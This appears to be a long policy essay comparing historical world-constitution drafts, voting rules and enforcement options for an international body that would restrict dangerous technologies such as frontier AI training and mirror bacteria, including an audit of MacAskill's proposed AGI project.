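Public opinion may favour a fairly broad mandate too. *Does the World Need a Government?* (Crawford 2025) summarises a survey experiment in nine countries by Farsan Ghassim, Jonas Tallberg and Maksim Zubok. People thought better of international organisations that had substantial powers to deal with real problems.

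A narrow mandate can still transfer enormous power. Clark's own plan would have abolished every national army within about ten years, which governments would surely have found harder to accept than the common calendar in the Chicago draft. Courts can also widen a narrow mandate. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat that an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, grew for use on his own farm. Judges could interpret a power over "dangerous technology" at least as broadly.

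Like Niebuhr, *Problem of World Government* warns of a gap between a world state's legal authority and the social and political realities. A narrow mandate reduces that gap but doesn't close it, because an agency that can enter American and Chinese data centres already needs an unusual degree of acceptance.

The case for narrow powers seems stronger for a body meant to stop a technology race, because its founders would have little time and would need rivals to sign. But they would probably have to add some way of sharing the benefits, as Clark himself did. His plan included a World Development Authority to help poorer regions.

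### Five designs

The Chicago draft came from the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, eleven scholars who began work in November 1945 and finished in 1947. Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, led the group, and Giuseppe Borgese, a professor of humanities there, was its secretary. They wanted to show what a world republic might look like, so that people could argue about something definite. They did not expect anyone to adopt their text, and they admitted in a foreword that the necessary conditions were missing, above all the willingness of Russia, "but not of Russia alone", to surrender sovereignty.

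*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) lists 19 areas of jurisdiction for a world government. The government could issue money, approve migration laws and take property for federal use if it paid compensation. Its president would also be chief justice, appoint the judges of the highest tribunal and chair the body that controlled the armed forces. The president could not judge disputes between the president and the legislature, but would still have a great deal of power for one person. As a counterweight, a "Tribune of the People" would defend minorities and individuals in court. The runner-up in the election for tribune would take the office, so that the majority could not fill it with its favourite.

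No government took up the draft. *A Constitution for the World* (Mann Borgese, Hooker and colleagues, 1965) republished it with commentaries. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, Giuseppe's widow, later campaigned for the law of the sea. The 1982 UN convention declared the deep ocean floor the common heritage of mankind, a much narrower version of the Chicago draft's claim that earth, water, air and energy belong to the whole human race.

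Clark wrote his best-known plan with Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor who had worked as a legal officer at the United Nations. Their 1958 book, *World Peace through World Law*, rewrites the UN Charter and prints the old and new texts side by side. According to a Japanese essay of the same title from the early 1960s, they had distributed 3,000 copies of an earlier version and used the hundreds of comments they received to revise it. Their plan would replace the Security Council and its veto with an Executive Council of 17 members, whom the General Assembly would elect and could remove. Regional UN courts could try people who broke the disarmament rules.

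Baratta thinks the book contributed substantially to the disarmament movement of the following years. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a framework for complete disarmament in stages, with inspections that no country could veto. The Cuban missile crisis came 13 months later, and the agreement led to nothing. Reformers are still rewriting the Charter. In 2024 an international study group presented a draft "Second UN Charter", which would add a parliamentary assembly and a council for the environment. Crawford reports that the original Charter provided for a review conference after ten years, but that governments have never held one.

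The Constitution for the Federation of Earth came from a campaign that the American activist Philip Isely led for decades. The Union of International Associations' *Preparing earth constitution* lists four sessions of the campaign's constituent assembly, from 1968 to 1991, and three sessions in the 1980s of a "provisional world parliament" that drafted world laws. No government has ratified the constitution.

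Excerpts published by Countercurrents (2018) list 41 powers for a world government, including supervising disarmament, controlling population growth and running national parks on a world scale. The text limits the government to the powers it defines, but the list limits very little because the last power is to serve humanity "in any and all ways" beyond the capacity of national and local governments. Another clause lets the government obtain "the correction of prejudicial communicative materials", which a future majority could use to censor its critics.

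The three complete drafts compare as follows.

| | Chicago draft, 1948 | Clark and Sohn, 1958 | Earth constitution, 1977, revised 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers listed | 19 areas, including peace, money, trade and migration | Disarmament and peace, plus some development aid | 41, covering most public policy |
| What stays with states | Powers the draft neither delegates nor forbids | Matters not directly related to peace | Internal affairs, subject to human rights |
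| Legislature | Council of 99, chosen by an elected convention | General Assembly elected by the world's peoples | Three houses: peoples, nations and counsellors |
| Executive | President, with a chancellor and cabinet | Executive Council of 17 | World Executive, whose members parliament can remove |
| Courts | Grand Tribunal of 60 and a Supreme Court of 7 | International Court of Justice, a tribunal for political disputes, regional courts | World judiciary |
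| Taxation | Federal taxes | A UN revenue system | Direct and indirect taxes |
| Individual rights | Bind the world government and states | Bind the UN | Bind the world government and states |

The last row may matter most to governments. Clark and Sohn's bill of rights restrains only the strengthened UN, whereas the Chicago draft strikes down any law, national or global, that discriminates by race or restricts the press. If adopted in 1948, the Chicago draft would have ended legal segregation in the American South and censorship in the Soviet Union, so both governments had a strong reason to refuse it. Clark and Sohn avoided that conflict, but their plan would have left both abuses in place.

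*The World's Constitution* (2025), by Adam Webb, a political scientist at the Hopkins-Nanjing Centre, is one of two more recent works that describe a system without writing out its articles. Webb fears that a world state built like an enlarged nation-state would be a technocracy that left people nowhere to escape to. He would divide power among many "spheres" of society and restrict the state to a limited role. People in the same territory could live under different systems of personal law. This is an attractive protection against tyranny, but somebody would still need the authority to stop a dangerous project, and dispersing power makes that authority harder to create.

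In *Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships* (2022), the historian Michael Bess describes a global federal system as it might look in about 2150. He expects worsening crises to push governments towards it through a century of small reforms. Weighted voting would replace the veto, and a world court would settle disputes under a world constitution. Bess also proposes a UN Office for Emerging Technologies, which neither the Chicago committee nor Clark and Sohn included. A century is far too long to wait if AI advances as quickly as many researchers expect, but governments could create the office before the federation.

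A world body may not need every organ in the table. Crawford reports that the political scientist Eva Erman argues global democracy requires supranational lawmaking and perhaps courts, but not necessarily a supranational executive. National governments could carry out the laws instead. That might work for environmental standards, but it is risky in a technology race, where the government that has to enforce a limit may also be the one breaking it.

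### A power over technologies that nobody has invented yet

Fifty countries signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, 20 days before the first atomic test. The Charter doesn't mention atomic weapons.

The Chicago committee knew about the bomb but wrote mainly about weapons. Under its draft, an Institute of Technology helps set technological limits on national militias, and more advanced arms are reserved for the world government. These limits would not cover a model that a company trains to write software, because it is not an armament. Another article has a planning agency judge the "social usefulness" of plans to exploit inventions, but it doesn't mention danger or specify what happens to a plan the agency judges unfavorably. Clark and Sohn's disarmament plan likewise covers weapons and armies.

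Drafters who want to cover future technologies can name them, describe the harm they might do, or let judges decide which ones are covered. Two cases show how each approach works. In the first, a company is about to train an AI model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a realistic number judging by Anthropic's recent models, and expects the model to do much of the company's AI research.

In the second, a laboratory is about to build a mirror bacterium. Its proteins would be made of right-handed building blocks, the mirror images of the left-handed ones in natural proteins. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could build one. Mirror-image molecules are harmless by themselves and could make good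 drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly.

### A list of named technologies

A list could read:

> No one may do any of the following without a licence from the Agency: (a) produce highly enriched uranium or separate plutonium; (b) train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations; (c) make a virus or bacterium named in Annex 1. The Assembly may amend this list by a two-thirds vote.

Everyone can tell in advance what this article forbids, and a court can apply it without guessing about the future. It also gives the Agency little room to extend its own power.

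But the AI company needs no licence, because its training run is a fifth below the limit. The company might have chosen that size for this reason. A company training a harmless weather model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need a licence. Lowering the limit would make the AI company need one too, along with many more companies training harmless models.

The annex also fails to cover mirror bacteria unless its drafters thought to include them. If the Assembly adds "mirror bacteria", a laboratory could still build mirror algae, but the broader term "mirror-image biological molecules" will require companies developing ordinary drugs to get licences.

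Amending a list can take years even when the danger is obvious. Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add them to its lists until November 2019, 20 months after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England.

### A test by capacity for mass harm

Drafters could describe the danger instead of the technology:

> No one may, without a licence from the Agency, carry on an activity that creates at least a 1 per cent chance of a single event killing more than one million people.

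Without the words "single event", the Agency would regulate cars, because road accidents kill more than a million people a year. Even with them, the article could cover a badly maintained dam above a large city. It would certainly cover nuclear arsenals if the risk of their owners going to war was high enough, so the nuclear powers would insist on an exemption.

This wording suits the mirror bacterium better than a list does, since nobody has to foresee the particular organism. But the laboratory could argue that its bacterium can't survive outside a special culture, which would bring the chance below 1 per cent. Each earlier step, such as making mirror versions of the cell's machinery, would also be harmless, so the Agency might have no jurisdiction until the last experiment.

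The AI case is harder because nobody can measure the chance. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of prediction, put it at 0.38 per cent. Those estimates cover all AI, and the risk from a single training run would be even harder to judge. The Agency might claim jurisdiction using the experts' figure but not the superforecasters', so in practice whoever chose the forecasters would decide the matter.

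The article would also not cover a country that used superintelligence to disarm its rivals without killing anyone, which is one of the main reasons to fear a race. Drafters could add "or enables one state to dominate others", but that could also describe many ordinary weapons and some kinds of trade policy.

### A general clause with judges

The most flexible wording lets a tribunal decide:

> The Tribunal may declare that a technology threatens peace or human survival, and that no state can control the threat alone. The Agency may then license that technology for two years. The Tribunal may renew the declaration after a new hearing. It may halt an activity for up to 60 days while it considers a case.

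General wording can cover dangers its drafters did not foresee. The UN Charter lets the Security Council act against a "threat to the peace", and in 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa to be one. The same phrase could already cover AI if no permanent member used its veto.

The Earth constitution comes closest to this approach. As excerpted in Countercurrents, it lets the world government assess innovations that "are or may be of supranational consequence" and control any that threaten widespread harm. Almost every successful invention has consequences across borders, so the power to assess covers nearly all of them. The constitution includes an agency for assessing technology, but this power doesn't require an independent judge to find a danger before the government imposes controls.

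Under the sample article, the Tribunal could hear biologists and prohibit the mirror bacterium before anyone built it, without restricting the drug companies. It could also exercise jurisdiction over the AI company despite the size of its model.

However, the Tribunal would need to define what it was regulating. If it declared that "artificial intelligence" was dangerous, the Agency would gain power over banks, hospitals and newspapers that use it. A declaration about "training a model that can do most AI research without people" would be far safer, but the judges would need evidence held by the company. An eleven-week investigation like METR's would outlast the 60-day halt.

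The Tribunal would also make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that it considers 1,000 new technologies, of which 10 are dangerous. If it identifies nine of those and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of the other 990, it will issue about 59 declarations, and about 50 of them will be mistaken. Mistaken declarations can outnumber correct ones in this way whenever dangerous technologies are rare. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. The experiments resumed under safety guidelines the following year, the feared epidemics never came, and scientists later used the technique to make human insulin for diabetics. A cautious tribunal with permanent powers might have stopped this research for decades.

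### Combining the three

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how drafters can combine general and specific wording. It bans toxic chemicals, listed or not, for any purpose it doesn't permit. Its lists determine which chemicals companies must declare and inspectors must check. The general ban therefore covered Novichok long before members listed it.

A technology article could divide the work in the same way. The list would apply automatically to known dangers. The Tribunal could temporarily add an activity if the evidence showed a serious possibility of mass death or of one state dominating the rest. That standard is vaguer than a 1 per cent threshold, but forecasters aren't precise enough to apply such a threshold. The addition would expire after two years unless the Assembly put it on the permanent list.

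> The Tribunal may add a specific activity to the list if it finds, and publishes its reasons for finding, that the activity could seriously threaten mass death or the domination of other states. It must define the activity as narrowly as the danger allows. The addition lapses after two years unless the Assembly confirms it.

In the AI case, once the Tribunal had defined the research ability that made the model dangerous, the company would need a licence regardless of the number of operations. The list would still require a licence for the weather model until the Assembly wrote an exception. In the biological case, the Tribunal could add the construction of any self-replicating mirror organism, which would cover algae and bacteria but not drugs.

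Some governments would think that even a temporary addition to the world body's powers gives up too much control. The European Union has a more cautious rule. It can use powers its treaties don't provide, but only to achieve one of its existing aims, and only if all the member governments agree and the European Parliament consents. Copying that rule would reassure the United States and China, but it would also let either of them block a limit on the technology it hoped to win the race with.

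## Distributing votes and vetoes

The sample articles on dangerous technology let an Assembly amend its list by a two-thirds vote. That could mean two thirds of the world's states, people or wealth, and each option would give at least one major power good reason to reject it.

### Why the simplest rules fail

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so China has the same vote as Nauru, which has about 13,000 people. Any 129 members are enough for a two-thirds majority. According to *The General Assembly*, a book chapter on UN reform, the 129 that pay least contribute about 1.6 per cent of the UN's budget together. The 129 least populous have less than a tenth of the world's people. Neither the United States nor China would let such a majority decide which AI models its companies may train. The rule also gives countries more votes if they split up, as Czechoslovakia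 did in 1993, going from one vote to two. Grenville Clark thought the great powers accepted equal votes in 1945 because they wanted an Assembly that mainly gave advice.

One person, one vote would suit India and China much better. By UN projections for 2026, India has about 1.48 billion people, China 1.41 billion and the United States 350 million, out of 8.3 billion worldwide. India and China would together have just over a third of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. The United States would have about 4 per cent.

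If governments cast those votes, the Chinese Communist Party would control a billion of them. *The General Assembly* proposes that national legislatures choose the delegates for the first eight years, and that voters choose at least half of them for the next eight years and all of them after that. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* suggests starting with an advisory chamber, which the UN General Assembly could create without the approval of the Security Council's permanent members. It points out that members of the European Parliament sit with their political allies rather than their compatriots. China's government would be unlikely to allow competitive elections for either body.

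Allocating votes by wealth would favour the United States, which produces about 26 per cent of the world's output at market prices, compared with about 18 per cent for China and 4 per cent for India. India, the world's most populous country, would have about a seventh of the American vote. China's economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for the lower cost of living there, so the two governments would disagree about which measure to use.

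### Rules already in use

The UN Security Council has 15 members and needs nine votes to act, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The Soviet Union cast about 80 vetoes in the UN's first ten years, mostly to keep out new members. The United States didn't cast one until 1970, because it had led a majority for much of that time and seldom needed a veto. A government's view of the veto therefore depends partly on how often it expects to be outvoted.

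The Security Council veto helped persuade the great powers to join the UN, but it also prevents the Council from acting against any of them. In a world body that regulates AI, a veto's effect on a technology race would depend on what happens when members can't agree. If companies need the body's permission for a large training run, an American or Chinese veto stops the run, but if they may go ahead until the body forbids it, the same veto allows the run to continue.

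The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives richer members more votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that a simple majority can approve loans and most policies, but major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has 16.49 per cent, so it can block any decision that needs 85 per cent. No other member can do this alone. Japan has 6.14 per cent, China 6.08 per cent and India 2.63 per cent.

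A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measures the influence of IMF members with the Banzhaf index. The index counts how often a member's departure would turn a winning group into a losing one, across all possible groups, and divides this by the total for all members. When decisions need half the votes, the United States has 23 per cent of the influence, well above its share of the votes. When they need 85 per cent, it has only 2.9 per cent, the same as Japan, China and Germany. Groups that reach 85 per cent seldom have votes to spare, so almost any large member can make them lose by leaving. However, the United States can do this to every winning group, while the other members can do it only to groups close to the threshold.

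Petróczy finds that influence matches votes most closely when the threshold is 58 or 60 per cent. But at 58 per cent only about a quarter of possible groups could pass a proposal, and at 60 per cent only a fifth. *Lit review of some international organisations* describes a trade-off in which a higher threshold makes agreement harder but leaves fewer countries outvoted.

Weights are also hard to change once countries depend on them. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that China's share of world output rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, nearly three times its share of IMF votes. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that reapplying the formula used in 2010 would raise China's voting share by over 7 percentage points and cut the United States' share by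 about 2.5. The United States would then have about 14 per cent, too little for a veto. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* describes a more recent proposal that avoids this problem by increasing members' contributions without changing their voting shares.

The European Union counts both states and people when it votes. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* explains that most laws need the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. At least four governments must oppose a law to block it, so Germany, France and Italy can't do so alone, even though they have nearly half the EU's people. These rules protect large and small countries from each other. The system works among governments that trade freely, share a court and don't expect to fight one another.

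### Formulas for a world assembly

Clark and Sohn's plan for rewriting the UN Charter sorted countries into bands by population. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have had 30 of the 568 seats, or 5.3 per cent. Together, the 12 largest countries would have had one seat for every 9 million people, and the other 87 independent countries one for every 3 million. According to Baratta, some decisions on political disputes would have needed four fifths of the Assembly. The four largest countries would have had just over a fifth of the seats, so they could have blocked those decisions by voting together.

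Population bands are simple, but they produce odd results. *The General Assembly* updates the scale and starts the top band at 300 million people. India would then have as many votes as the United States, despite having more than four times the population. Indonesia, with about 288 million people, would double its votes when it gained another 12 million, so its government would have a strong interest in the result of the next census.

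The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a smoother rule in 1946, in which a country's votes are proportional to the square root of its population. He assumed that each country's voters decide by majority how its delegate votes. If every voter is equally likely to go either way, the chance that one person breaks a tie among *N* voters is about 0.8/√*N*. India has about 4.2 times as many people as the United States, so one Indian is about half as likely to decide India's position as one American is to decide America's. Giving India about twice as many votes as the United States therefore gives each person roughly the same influence on the final result.

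However, real voters respond to the same news and the same parties, so large elections end in near-ties less often than coin tosses would. In 2004 the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues found that population to the power 0.9 fitted real elections better than the square root. Weighting votes this way would give India about 3.7 times as many votes as the United States, which is close to one person, one vote. Penrose's argument also doesn't apply to China, where voters don't choose the government in competitive elections.

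The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed setting each country's share of the votes by averaging its shares of the world's population, of contributions to the UN budget and of UN membership, which is 1/193 for every country. *The General Assembly* replaces contributions with economic output and, using 2017 figures, calculates that China would get 12.0 per cent of the votes, the United States 8.3 per cent and India 7.9 per cent. The equal membership shares make up a third of all votes, which gives small countries a reason to accept the change. In Oughton's summary of Schwartzberg's plan, ordinary binding decisions would need two thirds of the weighted votes, from countries with a majority of the world's population. Sanctions or the use of force could need as much as three quarters of the votes, from countries with two thirds of the population.

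Richard Hudson of the Center for War/Peace Studies promoted the Binding Triad, a longstanding idea for reforming the UN General Assembly (The Foreign Service Journal, 2006). Each country would cast one vote, and a resolution would become binding if its supporters included two thirds of the countries, represented two thirds of the people and paid two thirds of the UN's regular budget. WFM Canada (2017), a world federalist group, published a similar proposal that would apply only when the Security Council could not or would not act effectively.

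### One decision under eight rules

Suppose a world body with the UN's 193 members votes on cutting the limit on AI training by a factor of ten. The table shows whether some of the largest countries could block the cut if everyone else supported it. It uses projected populations for 2026, current shares of the UN budget and current IMF votes.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Could the US block alone? | Could the US and China block together? | Could India and China block together? |
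|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 129 states | No | No | No |
| One person, one vote | Two thirds of people | No (4%) | No (21%) | Yes (35%) |
| Square root of population | Two thirds of votes | No (2%) | No (7%) | No (9%) |
| Clark and Sohn's scale, updated | Two thirds of votes | No (5%) | No (11%) | No (11%) |
| Security Council | Nine of 15 members and no veto | Yes | Yes | Yes, by China's veto |
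| IMF | 85% of votes | Yes (16%) | Yes (23%) | No (9%) |
| EU double majority | 107 states with 65% of people | No | No | No |
| Binding Triad | Two thirds of states, people and budget | No | Yes, on budget (42%) | Yes, on people (35%) |

The same cut would pass under some of these rules and fail under others, even if no government changed its vote. Under the EU's rule, the United States, China and India could all oppose the cut and still lose, because three countries are too few to block it. The world body would then have to enforce the cut against the world's three most populous countries, all of which have nuclear weapons.

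The rules also differ in which countries could outvote the others. With one person, one vote, the 18 or so most populous countries could outvote the other 175. With one state, one vote, 129 small countries could outvote countries with nearly all of the world's people. The Binding Triad would prevent both, because the populous countries would be too few and the small ones would have too few people and pay too little.

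Only the Security Council's rule lets the United States and China each block the cut alone. The Binding Triad comes closest to a compromise. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN budget, so it could block the cut with Japan and Germany, which together pay about 13 per cent. China could block it with India. Each could stop a hostile majority if it kept a few important allies, but neither could do so alone. That is probably a better rule for a lasting government than a pure veto, but during a race neither power is likely to let its allies decide whether it has to stop.

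### An audit of MacAskill's 52 per cent scheme

The international AGI project that MacAskill proposes would give votes to investors. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing, which stay outside the project but keep to its conditions, would receive 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

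Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions need two thirds. They include which company builds the AGI, what values it has, when to release it and whether to amend the treaty.

The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal requires two thirds of the "vote share", and shares that carry no votes presumably don't count towards that. Whether America could reach this threshold alone then depends on who has bought the 23 per cent, and on whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes, which the draft leaves unclear. If the threshold were two thirds of all the equity, America could not reach it without help.

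| Who holds the 23 per cent | US share of votes if countries in good standing vote | US share if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, or nobody yet | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | 52 of 67, or 77.6% |
| Half companies, half countries | 52 of 88.5, or 58.8% | 52 of 78.5, or 66.2% |
| Countries only | 52 of 100, or 52% | 52 of 90, or 57.8% |

If companies buy all the equity on offer, the United States has more than two thirds of the votes and makes every major decision alone. The same is true before anyone has bought any equity. American control would end only when other countries had bought more than 1 percentage point of the equity, or more than 11 points if countries in good standing have no votes. The project might well choose its contractor and the AGI's values before then.

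The version in the proposal's summary would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree. The United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block a major decision. But the draft treaty, which is the text that would bind governments, omits this condition. The omission is probably an oversight, since the proposal's stated aims include "meaningful constraints on US power".

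MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, offer a simple model that shows how much the condition matters. They suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders have to conspire, and their wishes are independent, the chance that all four want to is about 0.2 per cent. But the voting rule determines how many leaders have to conspire. If the United States can make major decisions alone, the chance is 20 per cent. If it needs the support of five of its eight partners, the chance is again about 0.2 per cent, so in this model autocracy is about a hundred times as likely without the condition. The true chance of a conspiracy would be higher, because authoritarian movements often spread between countries.

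The original Intelsat had a safer rule, which the United States could never satisfy alone, however large its share of the votes became. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. European countries had to supply at least some of that, because Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 per cent. For some decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if there was no agreement within 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these but not block them for ever. An AGI treaty could similarly require American votes plus, say, half of all the others.

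### A coalition of democracies or every state

MacAskill and Hadshar want each country's votes to be weighted and fixed. They want weighting because, with one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. They want the votes fixed because AGI could make populations grow extremely fast, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take over. A country of 10 million that gave digital citizens the vote and doubled its population every month would outnumber everyone now alive in less than ten months.

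This is a strong argument against letting votes follow population automatically, but a weaker one for fixing them permanently, since fixed votes become unfair as countries change. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension. China's position at the IMF shows how unfair votes that adjust slowly can become in 25 years, even without digital citizens. Ebenezer Dukakis, who commented on the note, adds that fixed votes don't solve the problem inside each country, where a faction that multiplied fast enough could win national elections and take control of the country's votes in the project.

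The most controversial reason given for preferring a coalition of democracies is that a global democracy might be more likely to become authoritarian. The evidence is the 24-country survey in Forethought's note, in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the eight countries most likely to join the coalition.

The survey supports this less well than it seems to. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries, the same figure that MacAskill and Hadshar give for their eight. Figures range from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. The 64 per cent is probably an average weighted by population, in which India would have about two fifths of the weight. If so, the survey is mainly a reason to worry about giving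 votes to Indians, who already live in a democracy. Pew didn't survey China. It also found that hardly anyone suggested replacing democracy when asked how to improve it, so people who approve of a strong leader in a survey wouldn't necessarily vote to abolish elections.

There is better evidence for denying control to authoritarian governments. The Congressional Research Service says that Chinese officials have reportedly pressed the World Bank to improve China's rating in an important publication, and blocked a report that recommended reforming China's state-owned companies. A government that would interfere over a business ranking might do much worse over the values of a superintelligence. The same worry applies to any government with 52 per cent of the votes.

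MacAskill concedes the main objection to a coalition, that it leaves out most of humanity. The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's population, and poor, populous countries could afford very few of the votes for sale.

China is better able to refuse than most excluded countries and has little reason to accept. Even if it bought the entire 23 per cent, it would not have the votes to block a major decision, which takes just over a third. The United States and the other founders would have 67 per cent, enough to outvote it on everything. If China thinks its share of the votes is too small, it may set up a rival institution. The Congressional Research Service reports that dissatisfaction with the existing banks is widely thought to have helped motivate China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China has 26.4 per cent of the votes there, enough to block the most important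 decisions, which need three quarters. A rival bank does little harm, but a rival AGI project would create the race that the institution was supposed to prevent.

MacAskill leaves China out of the founders because he presumes the United States would otherwise refuse to join. He may be right, and a coalition without China could still stop its own members from racing one another. But an agreement meant to stop a race between the United States and China has to give China some way to block decisions that threaten it. Drafters could do this without changing anyone's equity by requiring 80 per cent of the votes for major decisions instead of two thirds. China could then block them if it bought the full 23 per cent, as the United States already could under the two-thirds rule. However, a dispute between the two could leave the project unable to decide what its AGI should value or when to release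 it. This deadlock would be safer than the present race only if the project's engineers had to wait for a decision before continuing.

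## Enforcing the rules and preventing tyranny

Any world body strong enough to stop the United States or China from building a forbidden AI system would also be strong enough to oppress everyone else. This is hard to avoid because, as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained in 1979, the more dangerous states are to one another, the more power a central agency needs to protect them. But the more power it has, the harder states will fight to control it. Fair voting rules help decide who directs the agency, but they don't limit what it can do to the people who lose the vote.

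### Enforcement against a nuclear power

The mildest penalty is to withhold benefits. Under MacAskill's Forethought plan for an international AGI project, a country that trains a forbidden model loses the cheap AI and other benefits offered to cooperating countries outside the project. Most countries would find that a heavy loss. A major power that expects to win the race would mind less, because it hopes to have better AI of its own soon.

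In the Blue and Green example, racing alone is worth 72 points and mutual restraint is worth 57. Suppose Green races and Blue responds only by withholding benefits. If inspectors are certain to catch Green, the benefits must be worth more than 15 points to deter it. If inspectors have only a half chance of catching Green, the benefits must be worth more than 30 points, about half the value of mutual restraint. Blue must also withdraw them before the race ends, because Green would have no use for them once it had won.

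MacAskill's draft treaty would also leave the other members unable to penalise the United States, because enforcement is a major decision, which takes two thirds of the votes, and the United States would have at least 52 per cent. The UN has the same fault, because a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. But the UN Charter requires a Council member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute it is party to, and an AI treaty could extend this rule to votes on penalties.

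Excluding a country from trade hurts more, but large countries can usually withstand it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves and cut off much of its trade. Russian output fell by less than 2 per cent that year and grew the next, and Russia continued the war. North Korea, which is far poorer, carried out five more nuclear tests after the Security Council imposed sanctions over its first one in 2006. A ban on selling chips is better targeted, because a country in a technology race needs them, but the country keeps the chips it already has. A large economy can also retaliate. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earth metals, and the two governments agreed to a truce within months.

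Inspectors could instead confiscate the chips, but they would need either the owner's permission or an army. UN inspectors could destroy Iraq's chemical weapons in the 1990s because Iraq had just lost a war, and Libya let the United States carry away its uranium centrifuges in 2004. Neither country had a nuclear weapon. If a nuclear power refused to cooperate, a world body could seize only what lay outside that country's borders, such as chips in transit or data centres that its companies ran abroad.

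Clark and Sohn proposed giving the UN its own Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 soldiers, according to Johnstone's *Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service*. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) builds on their plan and suggests a standing force of 600,000 to 1.2 million volunteers. It estimates that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 per person worldwide, compared with the $234 per person that countries now spend on their armed forces.

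Several of their rules, most of which come from Clark and Sohn, are meant to stop any one country from taking over the force. No nationality could make up more than 5 per cent of the soldiers or of the officers in any branch. No unit of more than 100 people could come entirely from one country. Soldiers would declare loyalty to the UN and take no instructions from their own governments. After two full terms, a soldier could choose to live in any country and become a citizen there.

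Even 600,000 soldiers would be less than half the size of the American armed forces and less than a third the size of China's. Such a force could overcome a major power only if that power had already disarmed. The purpose of the Clark and Sohn plan was universal disarmament, as Baratta explains, but a government that had hidden a few dozen warheads could still defy the force. Clark and Sohn therefore proposed keeping some nuclear weapons in UN custody, for the force to use only if a country used its own or was about to.

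In 1945 Harold Stassen, an American delegate at the conference that wrote the UN Charter, called for a UN air force armed with nuclear weapons to ensure that every nation gave up its own. Whoever commanded that air force could have threatened any city on earth. According to the Wilson Center, three American administrations considered giving the UN nuclear weapons in this way.

American support for even a modest UN force has faded since then. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush both proposed a force for peace operations, and Bill Clinton did so as a candidate. But in 1994 Clinton's administration declared that the United States "does not support a standing U.N. army", as the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?* recounts. The League of Nations once assembled an international force of about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers to keep order during a 1935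 vote on whether the Saar region should rejoin Germany. The soldiers never had to use their weapons, but Germany and France had both accepted the vote, so the force didn't have to coerce a major power.

The last resort is war. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a European league whose members would jointly attack any state that broke the treaty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Members of a modern league might or might not dare to attack a nuclear power. Suppose Green is racing alone, which leaves Blue expecting 8 points, and Blue could bomb Green's data centres. If the attack works, both sides return to restraint and Blue expects 57. If it starts a ruinous war, Blue gets 0. Blue then does better to attack whenever the chance of ruin is below 86 per cent. Even if Blue scores any catastrophe at minus 200, the limit is 32 per cent. A government that believed the race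 would decide everything could mean such a threat, but its rival might dangerously assume it was bluffing.

### Kill switches and split weights

Members of a joint project would have less need to punish one another if none of them could take the project over. MacAskill's main worry is that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. He proposes placing half the computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Of these safeguards, his draft treaty includes only the rule about location, and its wording would let the project put the whole non-American half in a single country.

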